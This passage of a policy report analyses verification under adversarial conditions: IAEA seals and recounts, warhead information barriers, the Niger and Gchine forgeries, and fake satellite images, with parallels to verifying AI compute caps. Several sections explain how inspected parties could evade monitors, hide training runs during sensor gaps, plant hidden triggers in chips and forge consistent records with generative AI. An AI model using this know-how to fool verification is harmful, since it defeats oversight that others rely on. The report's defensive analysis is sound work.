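Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency had counted 5,000 centrifuge rotors before the cameras came down. Three years later, Iran hands over workshop ledgers that list 2,000 more, and inspectors count 7,000. Iran controls both the contents of the ledgers and which rotors the inspectors see, so they would get the same count whether the ledgers were true or Iran had made 3,000 rotors, hidden 1,000, and written the ledgers to match the rest. Since the count is equally likely in either case, it gives the inspectors no reason to change their estimate of whether Iran cheated.

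A clerk could have written such a ledger in 1960, but inspectors could then hope to find contradictions in the supporting papers. Generative AI can now keep those papers consistent. Iran could not have forged signed images from the agency's own cameras without the keys, but the cameras took no images while they were packed away. Evidence from outside Iran, such as a foreign supplier's sales of the metal for the rotors, could narrow the range of possible totals, though only for materials that Iran had to import.

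Enriched uranium is a better case because inspectors can weigh and sample it again. The IAEA expects to re-establish the status of the stock using both Iran's reports and its own verification. If Iran presented all 440.9 kg and the measurements matched, most of the doubt about that material would disappear. The agency would still not know whether Iran had enriched more in the meantime at a plant inspectors have never seen. If Iran presented less and blamed the bombing for the shortfall, inspectors would have to search the rubble for traces of the missing uranium.

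The same division applies to AI. After a gap in monitoring, a verifier can recount the chips in a data centre, much as it can reweigh the uranium. But it cannot determine how many hours the chips ran during the gap, which is what a cap on training limits. At 10,000 chips, the run of 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier takes about 29 days. A verifier that loses its cameras and sensors for a month could therefore miss the whole run, and a later count of the chips would not reveal it.

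### A room that answers challenges

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Nature Communications, 2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues demonstrated something close to a seal for a whole room. While the verifier still has access, it installs antennas and a set of movable mirrors that reflect radio waves. The waves bounce off the walls, the mirrors and everything else in the room, and the antennas measure a pattern that differs with each arrangement of the mirrors. The verifier records the patterns for many arrangements and keeps this list secret. Months later, it sends one arrangement from the list, the mirrors move into place, and the antennas send back the new pattern. If somebody has moved the room's contents, the new pattern should no longer match the recorded one.

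The moving mirrors make this a challenge that the host can't answer with an old recording. If the mirrors were fixed, the host could record the correct pattern once and replay it for years after emptying the shelves. The experiment used 20 mirrors. If each could stop in only ten positions, there would be 10²⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to record.

However, a host could secretly measure many of the responses and train a model to predict the rest. A good enough model could then answer every challenge correctly even after the room had been emptied. The team estimated that this would take an attacker about eight weeks with 20 mirrors, and expected it to take longer with more. Unlike an ordinary seal, this one is directly vulnerable to progress in machine learning, because forging it means predicting its responses. The verifier can add mirrors, and it can send challenges often and at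 random times so that the host has difficulty measuring in secret for weeks without interruption.

The researchers named data centres among the possible uses. The method would probably suit a store of spare chips or a shut-down hall better than a working hall, where the pattern would change whenever a technician walked down an aisle or left a door open.

### What a verifier would seal in a data centre

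Spare chips are the easiest items to seal because they most resemble nuclear material in storage. Inspectors count them, close the crates, seal the storeroom and point a camera at the door. Chips that stay in the storeroom are not being used to train a model.

After comparing the servers in a rack with the declared inventory, an inspector can seal the rack door. The seal should later show whether anyone has added or removed a chip. But an intact seal is evidence only that the contents haven't changed since the door was closed, so it wouldn't reveal servers that had been relabelled before then.

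Cables may be the most important thing to seal, because the scheme that confines chips to groups of 128, with only slow links between groups, depends on nobody plugging in a faster cable. Inspectors could seal the unused sockets and the plugs of the permitted links. They would also have to seal their own cameras and sensors, as the IAEA does, since an operator who can open a sensor may be able to change what it reports.

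These seals keep the number of chips and the connections between them fixed, but they don't show what the chips are computing. Other methods have to determine that, and they depend on the hardware staying fixed.

Seals are also harder to use in data centres because the equipment needs constant repair. A cask of spent nuclear fuel can stay shut for years, but servers fail often. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, and sealing each one would take almost half as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. If, for illustration, one server in ten needs opening each year, technicians will break 1,250 seals a year for legitimate repairs, or three or four a day. An operator could then remove a chip by falsely reporting a fault.

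Sealing larger units takes fewer seals but exposes more chips each time one is broken. If each server has a 10% chance per year of a fault that requires breaking the seal, and faults are independent, the chance that a rack of eight servers stays sealed all year is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A hall of 500 servers sealed as one unit would need opening about once a week.

A verifier could keep an inspector on site to attend every repair, or it could film the work with cameras that sign their footage and take custody of each chip removed. Cameras cost less, but a technician can block the view, and the verifier would be relying on images when chips are easiest to swap. The operator could also leave failed servers in place, switched off, until the inspectors' next visit. At the same failure rate and with a visit every three months, about 2.5% of the servers would be out of use just before each visit,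 and half that on average. An operator might accept this loss to keep the hall shut, provided that idle spare servers were already inside to take over when one failed during a permitted run.

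## Warhead measurements with electronics neither side trusts

IAEA inspectors can weigh a container of uranium and take samples from it, but no government would let a rival do that to a nuclear warhead, because the results would reveal how the weapon works. American and Russian treaties have therefore mostly dealt with missiles and bombers, and the last one in force, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

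If a treaty required an owner to hand over a warhead, the owner could hand over a dummy and keep the real one. Radiation detectors could expose many dummies, since plutonium and uranium give off recognisable radiation. But the owner fears that the detector will record secrets, and the verifier fears that somebody has rigged it to approve everything. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that hidden functions in the electronics could do either.

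In arms control, certification reassures the warhead's owner about an instrument, and authentication reassures the verifier. The two conflict because the owner has to handle the instrument to certify it, which gives the owner a chance to tamper with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules under New START. Inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, the owner could spend eight hours partly dismantling it in their presence, and it stayed in the owner's storage between uses. The equipment consisted of simple neutron counters, used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

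### A green light or a red one

The usual proposal is an *information barrier*. The UK government describes it as processing data from a measuring device and giving only a pass or a fail, so the full readings stay hidden.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The IAEA had to reach credible, independent conclusions without gaining access to weapon design information. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* reports that the instruments resembled ordinary safeguards equipment. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* explains that, behind the information barrier, they checked whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained and how much there was. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

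Britain and Norway held the first field test of their two prototypes in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that the two countries had swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain an inspecting state without nuclear weapons.

When an information barrier checks a warhead, the verifier has to establish that the barrier itself can be trusted. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, observed that project teams usually expect the warhead's owner to supply the barrier, which makes certification fairly straightforward and authentication extremely difficult. The barrier's green light is also about the easiest evidence to fake. A forged log may contain contradictions that expose it, but the verifier can't detect a false green light by studying it, however good or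 bad the forger's generative models are. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written from the viewpoint of people who look for weaknesses in security devices, warned that information barriers were particularly likely to make people feel secure without protecting them.

### Build several, take some apart

A verifier can gain trust in a measuring device by choosing it at random. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the warhead's owner presents several supposedly identical copies of the device, and the verifier picks one to measure the warhead and another to take home and dismantle. The verifier can't dismantle the copy that made the measurement, because it has held secret data.

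Kowitt and colleagues suggest that, if the verifier supplies *n* copies, the owner take apart all but two and the two sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies both survive. A single rigged copy among ten survives one time in five. Comparing its results with the other copy's would expose it if it falsified measurements, but not if it only leaked secrets. The calculation also assumes that whoever dismantles a rigged copy will recognise the tampering.

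Hauck's team at Los Alamos was more concerned about the people making the choice. Stage magicians can steer a volunteer towards a particular card, and an owner could steer inspectors towards one box by putting it within easy reach and hurrying them. Someone could also swap the chosen box during a distraction, such as a fire alarm or a birthday cake. People often miss such swaps, and may give reasons for a choice they did not make. The team advised sealing each component as soon as the inspectors choose it, which makes the method depend on seals.

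Philippe and colleagues proposed a box that the verifier supplies and the owner uses only once. The owner runs the inspection in front of the inspectors and commits to the answers without revealing them. The box then belongs to the owner, who can take it apart and test it for as long as necessary before releasing the answers. If the box shows only pass or fail and sits in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, a dishonest verifier could smuggle out information only through the pattern of passes and fails. But an owner who disliked the answers could claim to have found a fault and release nothing.

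### Fewer and larger parts

Taking a box apart helps only if experts can understand what they find. A modern processor has millions of components with details about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to show. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues judged in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (2016) that processors were likely to be the hardest part of treaty equipment to verify.

Researchers at Princeton therefore built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its few thousand transistors are large enough to see under an optical microscope, and nobody in 1975 had much reason to plant a hidden function for warhead inspections. But Kowitt and colleagues object that such a machine still runs software, which the parties also have to authenticate.

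Their own instrument has no software. It is built on a scale of centimetres from about 500 resistors, transistors and other parts, and it counts neutrons that have passed through the object. Slower neutrons take longer to cover the two metres to the detector, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit counts arrivals in two time windows, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies that it does not, and a row of lights shows each total.

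Highly enriched uranium, standing in for a warhead, gave a ratio of 0.372 between the two counts, while a fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482. The difference was about six times its statistical uncertainty, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of the parts, so the owner has few places to search for a leak. But the team used simple plates at opposite extremes of enrichment and did not test fakes with the wrong shape. It also did not work out how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the high-voltage supply, or how to stop somebody planting a rigged part at the factory.

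### Random settings

Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering without opening the instrument. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program random inputs to find bugs. The verifier runs the instrument at a secret list of random settings, records the results and hands the instrument over. After the inspection, the verifier runs the same list again. Different results suggest that someone has changed the instrument, possibly in a part that a hash of the main program would not cover.

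In the experiment, a gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer measured a weak caesium source at 100 settings. Radioactive decay is random, so two runs never match exactly, even without tampering. For each setting, the team calculated (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*) in each of 1,024 energy channels, where *a* and *b* are the counts from the two runs, and averaged the values across channels. The average is close to 1 if the runs differ only by chance.

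The team then wrote two attacks. One ran only from 2 to 3 pm, the time of the supposed inspection. It duplicated a random tenth of the detected gamma rays so that a warhead missing a tenth of its material would look complete. The random settings included clock times between 1 and 4 pm, and 38 of the 100 repeat measurements crossed the alarm threshold of 2. No repeat measurement on the untampered system crossed it.

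The other attack added or removed counts to bring the total closer to the expected figure. Of the 100 measurements, 70 crossed a threshold of 4. The team had raised the threshold because the honest runs differed more this time, probably due to detector drift, but there was still one false alarm.

The random settings triggered both attacks often. If a trigger covered only one in 180 possible settings, 100 random tries would have a 43% chance of hitting it at least once. Malicious code could also stay inactive until the detector registered weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, and tests with caesium would then never reveal it. Vavrek and colleagues expected their method to be of limited use for information barriers, whose one to six bits of output leave little to compare.

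### Comparing warheads without recording them

Other proposals avoid recording the secret. Philippe and colleagues describe one in which the owner supplies film that already carries the negative image of a reference warhead. The inspectors watch as radiation passes through another warhead onto the same film. If the two warheads match, the images cancel and the film comes out evenly grey. For example, if every spot should end up with 1,000 neutron hits and the reference warhead lets 600 through to one spot, the owner loads 400 there beforehand. A matching warhead brings the total to 1,000, the same as everywhere else, so the finished film doesn't reveal the 600.

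An owner might prepare a special negative to match a fake, so the verifier decides which negative goes with which warhead only after the owner has prepared them all. Suppose there are 25 warheads to check, one of them fake, plus the reference and 26 negatives. The fake is paired with the negative made for it one time in 26, so the verifier catches the owner about 96% of the time. A mismatch also leaves an image that reveals something of the design, which further deters cheating.

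This is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated such a comparison with neutron detectors that contain no electronics. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) disguised the measurement by placing a foil of undisclosed composition in the neutron beam.

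A panel of mostly Sandia specialists reviewed an earlier version of the film proposal in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). They considered the verifier's late choice one of the proposal's most important features and thought it could be valuable in other inspections. But they saw no way to do without a reference that the verifier already knows to be a warhead. Without one, the objects could all match because they were all empty containers. The verifier might take the reference from a deployed missile, but would then have to maintain a chain of custody for it.

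Anybody can produce an evenly grey film, so the films are weak evidence for someone who did not see the inspectors make their choice. The panel noted that other governments may also want evidence that the two sides have not colluded.

### The claim that nobody can prove electronics safe

The same difficulty with electronics arises in work on AI. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes "one review" as finding "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The linked source appears to be *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), a research paper that proposes a way to protect warhead secrets without electronics or software. The quotation is therefore better read as one team's reason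 for avoiding electronics than as the finding of a review.

Later work supports this view, but some of it comes from the same people. Danagoulian also co-wrote the 2019 and 2026 neutron papers, and Vavrek, who called authentication an open problem in 2024, was on the 2016 team. Philippe and d'Errico provide more independent support in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), where they warn that hardware can be manipulated below the level of a single transistor. A Sandia paper, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, also describes trust in the measuring system as a major unsolved challenge.

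The task may still be possible, even without an accepted method. Engineers can prove mathematically that a simple circuit's design meets its specification, but they also need evidence that the factory built that design.

### When the secret is an AI model

A developer's secrets include the model's weights, the training methods and customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the weights are easy to copy once somebody has access to them. Their size still offers some protection. A trillion 8-bit weights occupy 8 trillion bits, which would take about 22,000 years to leak through a barrier that released one bit per check and made a million checks a day. A customer's message or a short description of a training technique might be only a few thousand bits and could leak within minutes. Even a deliberate malfunction can reveal one bit, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree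 in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

A verifier checks a recorded AI job by rerunning it instead of measuring radiation. Each side can run an identical digital copy of the job on its own computer, and they can release a result only if the outputs match. Cankaya's data-centre design relies on this, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

But the chips that repeat the job have to be powerful, and 500 analogue parts cannot run a language model. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors. Random selection suits mass-produced chips in one respect, because a site with 100,000 of them can spare a few hundred for dismantling. However, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

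Random inputs can reveal more about an AI chip than about a barrier that reports only pass or fail, because the chip returns long strings of numbers. They would still be very unlikely to expose a hidden function triggered by one particular 64-bit number. A trillion random tries would have about one chance in 18 million of finding it.

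## Forged documents in the Iran and Iraq nuclear investigations

Sensors and seals cover only the places and times for which they were installed. Much of the evidence about what a state did years ago, or in a building no inspector has seen, comes from contracts, letters and company records. The IAEA had to assess forged documents that incriminated Iraq, and it may have received an altered record that supported Iran's defense.

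### The Niger papers

In late 2002 the United States and Britain were arguing that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American case included a report that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tons of uranium from Niger. A foreign intelligence service had sent the CIA what it described as the verbatim text of the agreement.

An Italian journalist gave the papers themselves to the US embassy in Rome that October. A State Department analyst soon became suspicious because a companion document with the same embassy stamp described a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the major powers. CIA analysts did not obtain copies until January 2003, partly because they thought they already had the text. But a transcription leaves out stamps, letterheads and signatures, which contained much of the evidence of forgery. A Senate committee later faulted the CIA for the delay, according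 to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

By then the allegation had appeared in a US intelligence estimate and a State Department fact sheet. Britain had published a broader claim about uranium from Africa, and President Bush repeated it in the State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. US officials said Bush's statement also relied on evidence about another African country, though one conceded that this evidence did not amount to much (Ensor, 2003, *Fake Iraq documents 'embarrassing' for U.S*).

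The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February. The agency compared their "form, format, contents and signatures" with those of genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government. On 7 March its director general told the UN Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*), and outside experts agreed. Four days later the CIA accepted the finding in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), adding that the United States had expressed doubts when it handed the papers over.

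The errors were crude. Ensor's sources described the signature of Niger's president as "childlike" and clearly not his. Another letter, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. Elsewhere the forger cited an outdated law and put a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. An examiner could catch the wrong weekday with a calendar, but needed genuine specimens to catch the false signature.

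Proving a document false does not prove that the event it describes never happened. The IAEA called these specific allegations unfounded and promised to follow up any new evidence. It separately reported no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, drawing on a wider investigation that included interviews and 218 inspections.

### A company that closed twice

Iran told the IAEA that Gchine, a uranium mine and processing plant in southern Iran, had always been a civilian project. It said that its atomic energy organisation had hired a company called Kimia Maadan to build the plant, that the contract ended in June 2003, and that the company left the official register on 8 June. Iran gave the IAEA a document to support that date.

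In 2018 Israel announced that it had seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear files in Tehran. One page concerns the closure of the company Kimia Maadan Natanz. The typed text dates the general assembly's dissolution of the company to 22 December 2001 and the official announcement to 7 February 2002. Above these dates, somebody has written 22 May 2003 and 8 June 2003 in blue ink. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Gchine Coverup*, interpret the handwriting as instructions for producing a false record. They argue that Iran had built Gchine for a military programme and needed a civilian contractor that had survived until 2003.

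The typed page also has an announcement number, 32/40479. Albright and Burkhard searched an official Iranian database for other companies' announcements and compared the numbers.

| Date of announcement | Numbers found, all beginning with 32/ |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2002 | 40456, 40478, 40496 |
| 8 June 2003 | 9117, 9148 |
| 19 June 2003 | 11024, 11077 |

The company's number comes immediately after one issued on 7 February 2002 and is far from those of June 2003. This fits if the numbering restarts each Iranian year, which begins around 21 March. The typed date was the 324th day of its year, so reaching 40,479 would have taken about 125 announcements a day. The handwritten date was the 80th day of its year. The highest number found at that point was 9,148, or about 114 a day, whereas reaching 40,479 would have taken more than 500 a day.

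Whoever wrote the new dates made another mistake by shifting them by different amounts. In the Iranian calendar, the writer kept each day, changed the year from 80 to 82, and changed every month to the third, whether it had been the tenth or the eleventh. This moved Kimia Maadan's own decision by 516 days but the official announcement by only 486. The writer also changed dates in newspaper notices about two other companies on the same page. In the altered version, the announcement about Kimia Maadan comes before one of these companies decided to dissolve, but in the original it comes after.

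This is good evidence for the typed date, but it is incomplete. Albright and Burkhard had not seen the document that Iran gave the IAEA, and they describe Kimia Maadan Natanz only as "likely" to be the company Iran had declared. They could not find the company's announcement in the database under either date, but the search function was unreliable, so its absence means little. The number also does not show who wrote in blue ink. An IAEA report from February 2008 contained the date of 8 June 2003, so somebody outside Iran could have added that date to a genuine page later. Even if that happened, the date Iran gave the agency was wrong, provided the typed record is genuine and concerns the same company.

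Other documents from the archive are relevant to motive. Norman and Rasmussen (2022), in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*, reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 and discussed falsifying company records. An inspected party that knows the inspectors' questions can write records to answer them. A data-centre operator who learns which logs the verifier will sample can do the same. But because these documents come from the same archive as the Gchine page, they do not independently confirm the reading of that page.

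In 2015 the IAEA found that activities at the Gchine mine were consistent with what Iran had declared, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*.

### When the accused state alleges forgery

Iran was alleging forgery long before the archive appeared. Western governments had given the IAEA documents about what the agency called the "alleged studies", supposedly secret Iranian work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile cone that could hold a nuclear warhead. In June 2008, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, rejected all the documents as fabrications. According to his account in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008), inspectors had shown Iran 86 pages on a screen because the United States would not let them hand over copies. He said that none of the pages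 had a classification mark and that the few letters did not follow the defence ministry's format. Soltanieh later wrote that the United States had not provided originals because it had none, according to Reuters' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

The journalist Gareth Porter, writing for the news agency IPS, accused the IAEA of a double standard. The IAEA had rejected the Niger papers partly for errors of form, yet it complained that Iran was discussing only the form of the Iran papers, not their substance. A senior IAEA official conceded that the Iran papers lacked security markings but told Porter that this was "not a killer argument", because the governments that supplied the papers might have removed the markings.

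The official's explanation is plausible, since governments do remove details to protect their sources, but the missing details are among those an examiner would compare. The cases also differed in who could provide genuine documents for comparison. Niger's government could supply ordinary letters, and the accusation was mainly against Iraq. Only Iran was likely to have a full set of its own secret military correspondence, and it had an obvious interest in which examples inspectors saw.

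Such disputes are hard to settle, as with a letter that an engineering firm sent to Kimia Maadan in May 2003. The IAEA's copy, which came from a government it did not identify, had handwritten notes naming people who appeared elsewhere in the alleged studies. Iran produced an original without the notes. The IAEA official suggested to Porter that Iran might have whited out the notes, or that there were two originals. Porter replied that the agency could have asked the engineering firm. The agency argued that the original showed a link between the papers and Iran, but the letter could be genuine even if someone had forged the notes on the copy.

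The letter is also hard to reconcile with Albright and Burkhard's reading of the Gchine page because, going by the typed dates, the company had closed more than a year before the engineering firm wrote to it. Kimia Maadan Natanz may have been only one of several related companies, or the business may have continued after its legal closure. The engineering firm's files might also resolve this.

Iran has rejected the archive just as firmly. When Israel's prime minister presented what he called "half a ton" of documents in 2018, Iran's foreign minister mocked him as a boy who could not stop crying wolf (Linn, 2018, *Iran mocks Israeli prime minister as 'boy who cried wolf'*). In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran described material from Israel as forged and questioned the authenticity of photographs.

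Physical evidence let inspectors bypass part of this argument. After receiving material from the archive, the IAEA found traces of processed uranium at all three undeclared places it visited in 2019 and 2020. Iran blames sabotage at two of the sites, but the Arms Control Association notes that Iran has not given the agency a technically credible explanation for the uranium there. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of the four places it had investigated were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. The uranium traces make it much less likely that the whole archive is an invention, but they don't authenticate every page and have no bearing on the dates on the Gchine record.

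### What a forger could correct today

A forger using today's AI models could avoid almost every known error in the Niger papers within an afternoon. With a few genuine letters to copy, an image model could reproduce the letterhead, the stamp and a convincing presidential signature. A language model could look up who was foreign minister in October 2000, cite the law then in force and correctly give 7 July as a Friday.

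The forger could then add supporting paperwork. A real uranium sale would involve hundreds of papers, such as shipping quotations, complaints about late payment and minutes of routine meetings. A model can draft all of these and keep them consistent, as it can the papers behind a false data-centre log. The IAEA explained that it took the alleged studies seriously because they were detailed, generally consistent and apparently from several sources. A forger can now produce detail and consistency with little effort. Separate sources still matter, but only if the verifier can establish that they did not all get their papers from the same forger.

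As forgeries improve, their quality also reveals less about who made them. A good forgery no longer suggests a government, although a crude one may still suggest an amateur. In 2003, Ensor reported, most experts ruled out American, British and Israeli intelligence as the source of the Niger papers because those services could have done much better.

The Gchine alteration would be harder to make convincing. A model could make the page look right by keeping the events in order and choosing a believable number for June 2003, such as 32/9130, which lies between two numbers issued on 8 June. But the registry has probably given that number to another company, which may have its own copy of the announcement. Iranian rules also require companies to publish such notices in national newspapers, so a newspaper from early 2002 should contain the original notice, and the papers of June 2003 should not.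 A model could not change the copies already in libraries, even if it generated a perfect image of either newspaper.

### Telling generated documents from real ones

Recent tests suggest that if forgers no longer make obvious mistakes, verifiers may struggle to tell generated documents from real ones by their appearance. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that people wrongly identified real receipts and lists as synthetic 51.3% of the time, the category in which they did worst. They explained these mistakes by pointing to creases, warped edges and uneven alignment, all of which occur on real receipts. The study recommends training people to distinguish ordinary flaws of paper and photography from signs of AI.

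Software also has trouble detecting fake documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on documents of the kind found in invoices, expense reports and medical records. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real image. The average AUC was more than 7% lower for documents than for the natural images researchers usually use to test detectors. Training the detectors on documents recovered part of the loss.

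Neither study used government files or computer logs, and professional examiners with genuine specimens should do better than people judging a receipt alone. But false alarms are a serious problem for a verifier because most documents it sees will be genuine. If a company hands over 10,000 genuine documents and 100 forged ones, examiners who reject 51.3% of the genuine documents will flag 5,130 of them. Even if they also catch every forgery, fewer than 2% of the flagged documents will be forged. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would still flag 200 genuine documents along with the 100 forgeries. Flags with that error rate could help a verifier choose which documents to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for accusing a government.

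A laboratory can also examine an original document's ink, paper and pen pressure, and may be able to tell whether somebody added a note years after the typing. Iran received the alleged studies as images on a screen, so its experts could not run such tests. Many modern records have no physical original. For these, the file's appearance matters less than who made it, who has held it since, and whether anybody outside received a copy or a hash at the time. A US intelligence official told Ensor that those who passed the Niger papers to the IAEA admitted they did not know where the information had come from.

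### Records in other people's hands

Company registers, newspapers and bank ledgers are useful because other people made them for their own reasons, usually before anyone knew inspectors would be interested. Numbered registers also make a changed date easier to detect, because moving one announcement from February 2002 to June 2003 leaves a gap in its old position and conflicts with the existing entries in its new one.

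This protection is weaker when the inspected party is a state. Iran's own register contradicted its account, and the database that Albright and Burkhard searched was on a government website. A government willing to rewrite such a database could use AI to renumber thousands of entries consistently, which would once have taken many clerks. Printed newspapers, certificates kept by companies, and any copies abroad could still expose the changes. A verifier can make such forgery harder by copying public registers as soon as an agreement begins, before it has any particular question. It should avoid asking for single entries, since that would reveal what it suspects.

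The same approach applies to the data-centre operator who invents three weeks of customer-service jobs. The operator can use generative AI to fabricate the contracts, invoices and customer complaints. The verifier should ask the customers for their records and ask their banks whether the payments arrived on the dates claimed. Foreign customers and banks are more useful than domestic ones because the inspected state has less control over their files. Manufacturers' sales records and other countries' customs files can expose the false paperwork used in chip smuggling. The verifier may have no outside record to check a developer's logs against unless it receives hashes of them from the start.

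Accurate outside records can also mislead. A state could set up a real company abroad and have it pay real money for computing that never took place. The bank would correctly confirm every transfer. This form of staging takes money and accomplices, and it leaves a foreign company for investigators to examine. Even when a payment is genuine, it shows only that somebody paid for computing, not what the chips did.

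## AI-generated satellite images and the dismissal of real ones

A state can forge its own records, but it does not make the images that other countries' satellites take of it. But those images are easy to imitate. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases around the Gulf. False satellite images of the damage were circulating online the same day.

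### The false images and how people exposed them

In the best-known example, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted two pictures on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) identified the site as a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles, and the "after" picture was an AI-altered version of it. The post had more than 950,000 views by late March. An AFP story in the Taipei Times (2026) reported that the altered picture had millions of views across social media.

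The same pair appears to have been on Facebook on the first day of the war, and a fact-checker took a screenshot of it that evening. Schenk (2026), in *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, laid one picture over the other and found two extra structures on a nearly flat roof. An explosion couldn't have added them, and if builders had added them over several months, the same vehicles would be unlikely to be parked in exactly the same places. By 3 March, Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, had also found that the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI.

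Another picture seemed to show a crater where American forces had bombed the painted outline of a fighter jet. According to Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, a Facebook page posted it on 6 March and it drew more than 224,000 reactions. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and within four days AFP reported finding Google's watermark in it too. Somebody else posted an image of burning Qatari oil tanks under the name and logo of MizarVision, a real Chinese company that analyses satellite images. DW noticed that the smoke plumes were near-identical copies. The attribution could be recognised as false without examining the smoke, because MizarVision had already announced in February that any X account in its name was an impostor.

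Most of the visual clues were mistakes that a more careful forger would avoid, for example by leaving the roofs alone, varying the smoke and using a model that adds no watermark. Comparing a suspect image with an independent one of the same place would still work. Vantor, an American satellite company, used its own images to help show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were false.

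Although the Tehran Times picture was fake, genuine images showed damage to the base in Bahrain, and Ynetnews reported that images from the American company Planet Labs showed damage to a US-made radar in Qatar.

Iranian state-affiliated news agencies also published many satellite images that proved to be genuine. Washington Post reporters examined 128 images from these agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). They compared the images with free ones from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite system, and with Planet's where available. They verified 109, set aside 19 because the comparison was inconclusive, and found no manipulation in any of the images.

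Copernicus images are too coarse to settle every case. They can confirm that a hangar burned down, but not that a missile hit a lorry, because each pixel in the sharpest images from its Sentinel-2 satellites covers 10 metres by 10. A hangar measuring 60 metres by 40 fills 24 pixels, while a lorry fills less than one.

Genuine images can also mislead. Iran chose which ones to publish, and the reporters found ten damaged structures in Planet's images that did not appear in Iran's. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the images, suggested that American commanders might have made empty parts of bases look occupied. Checking an image for signs of AI would not reveal that kind of staging.

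### A state's own satellite and a picture on a social network

Israel's satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel took 50,000 satellite photos of Iran in Operation Roaring Lion*. A state with its own satellites can control the whole chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence and when. Its staff choose what to photograph and when, and the satellite sends the data to a ground station they control, which passes it to the analysts. To insert a false image, a forger would have to break into that system or recruit somebody inside it, and making the image more realistic would not help with either. If the analysts doubt an image, they can photograph the place again on a later pass.

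Most people who see a satellite image on a social network are looking at a copy of a copy, with no reliable record of which satellite took it or when. Brady Africk, a researcher who works with public sources, told DW that many people assume satellite images are hard to fake because they are complicated to take.

But a secure chain of custody convinces only the state that controls it. Other governments have to trust that this state didn't fabricate the image, the same problem Simmons faced with the first borehole design.

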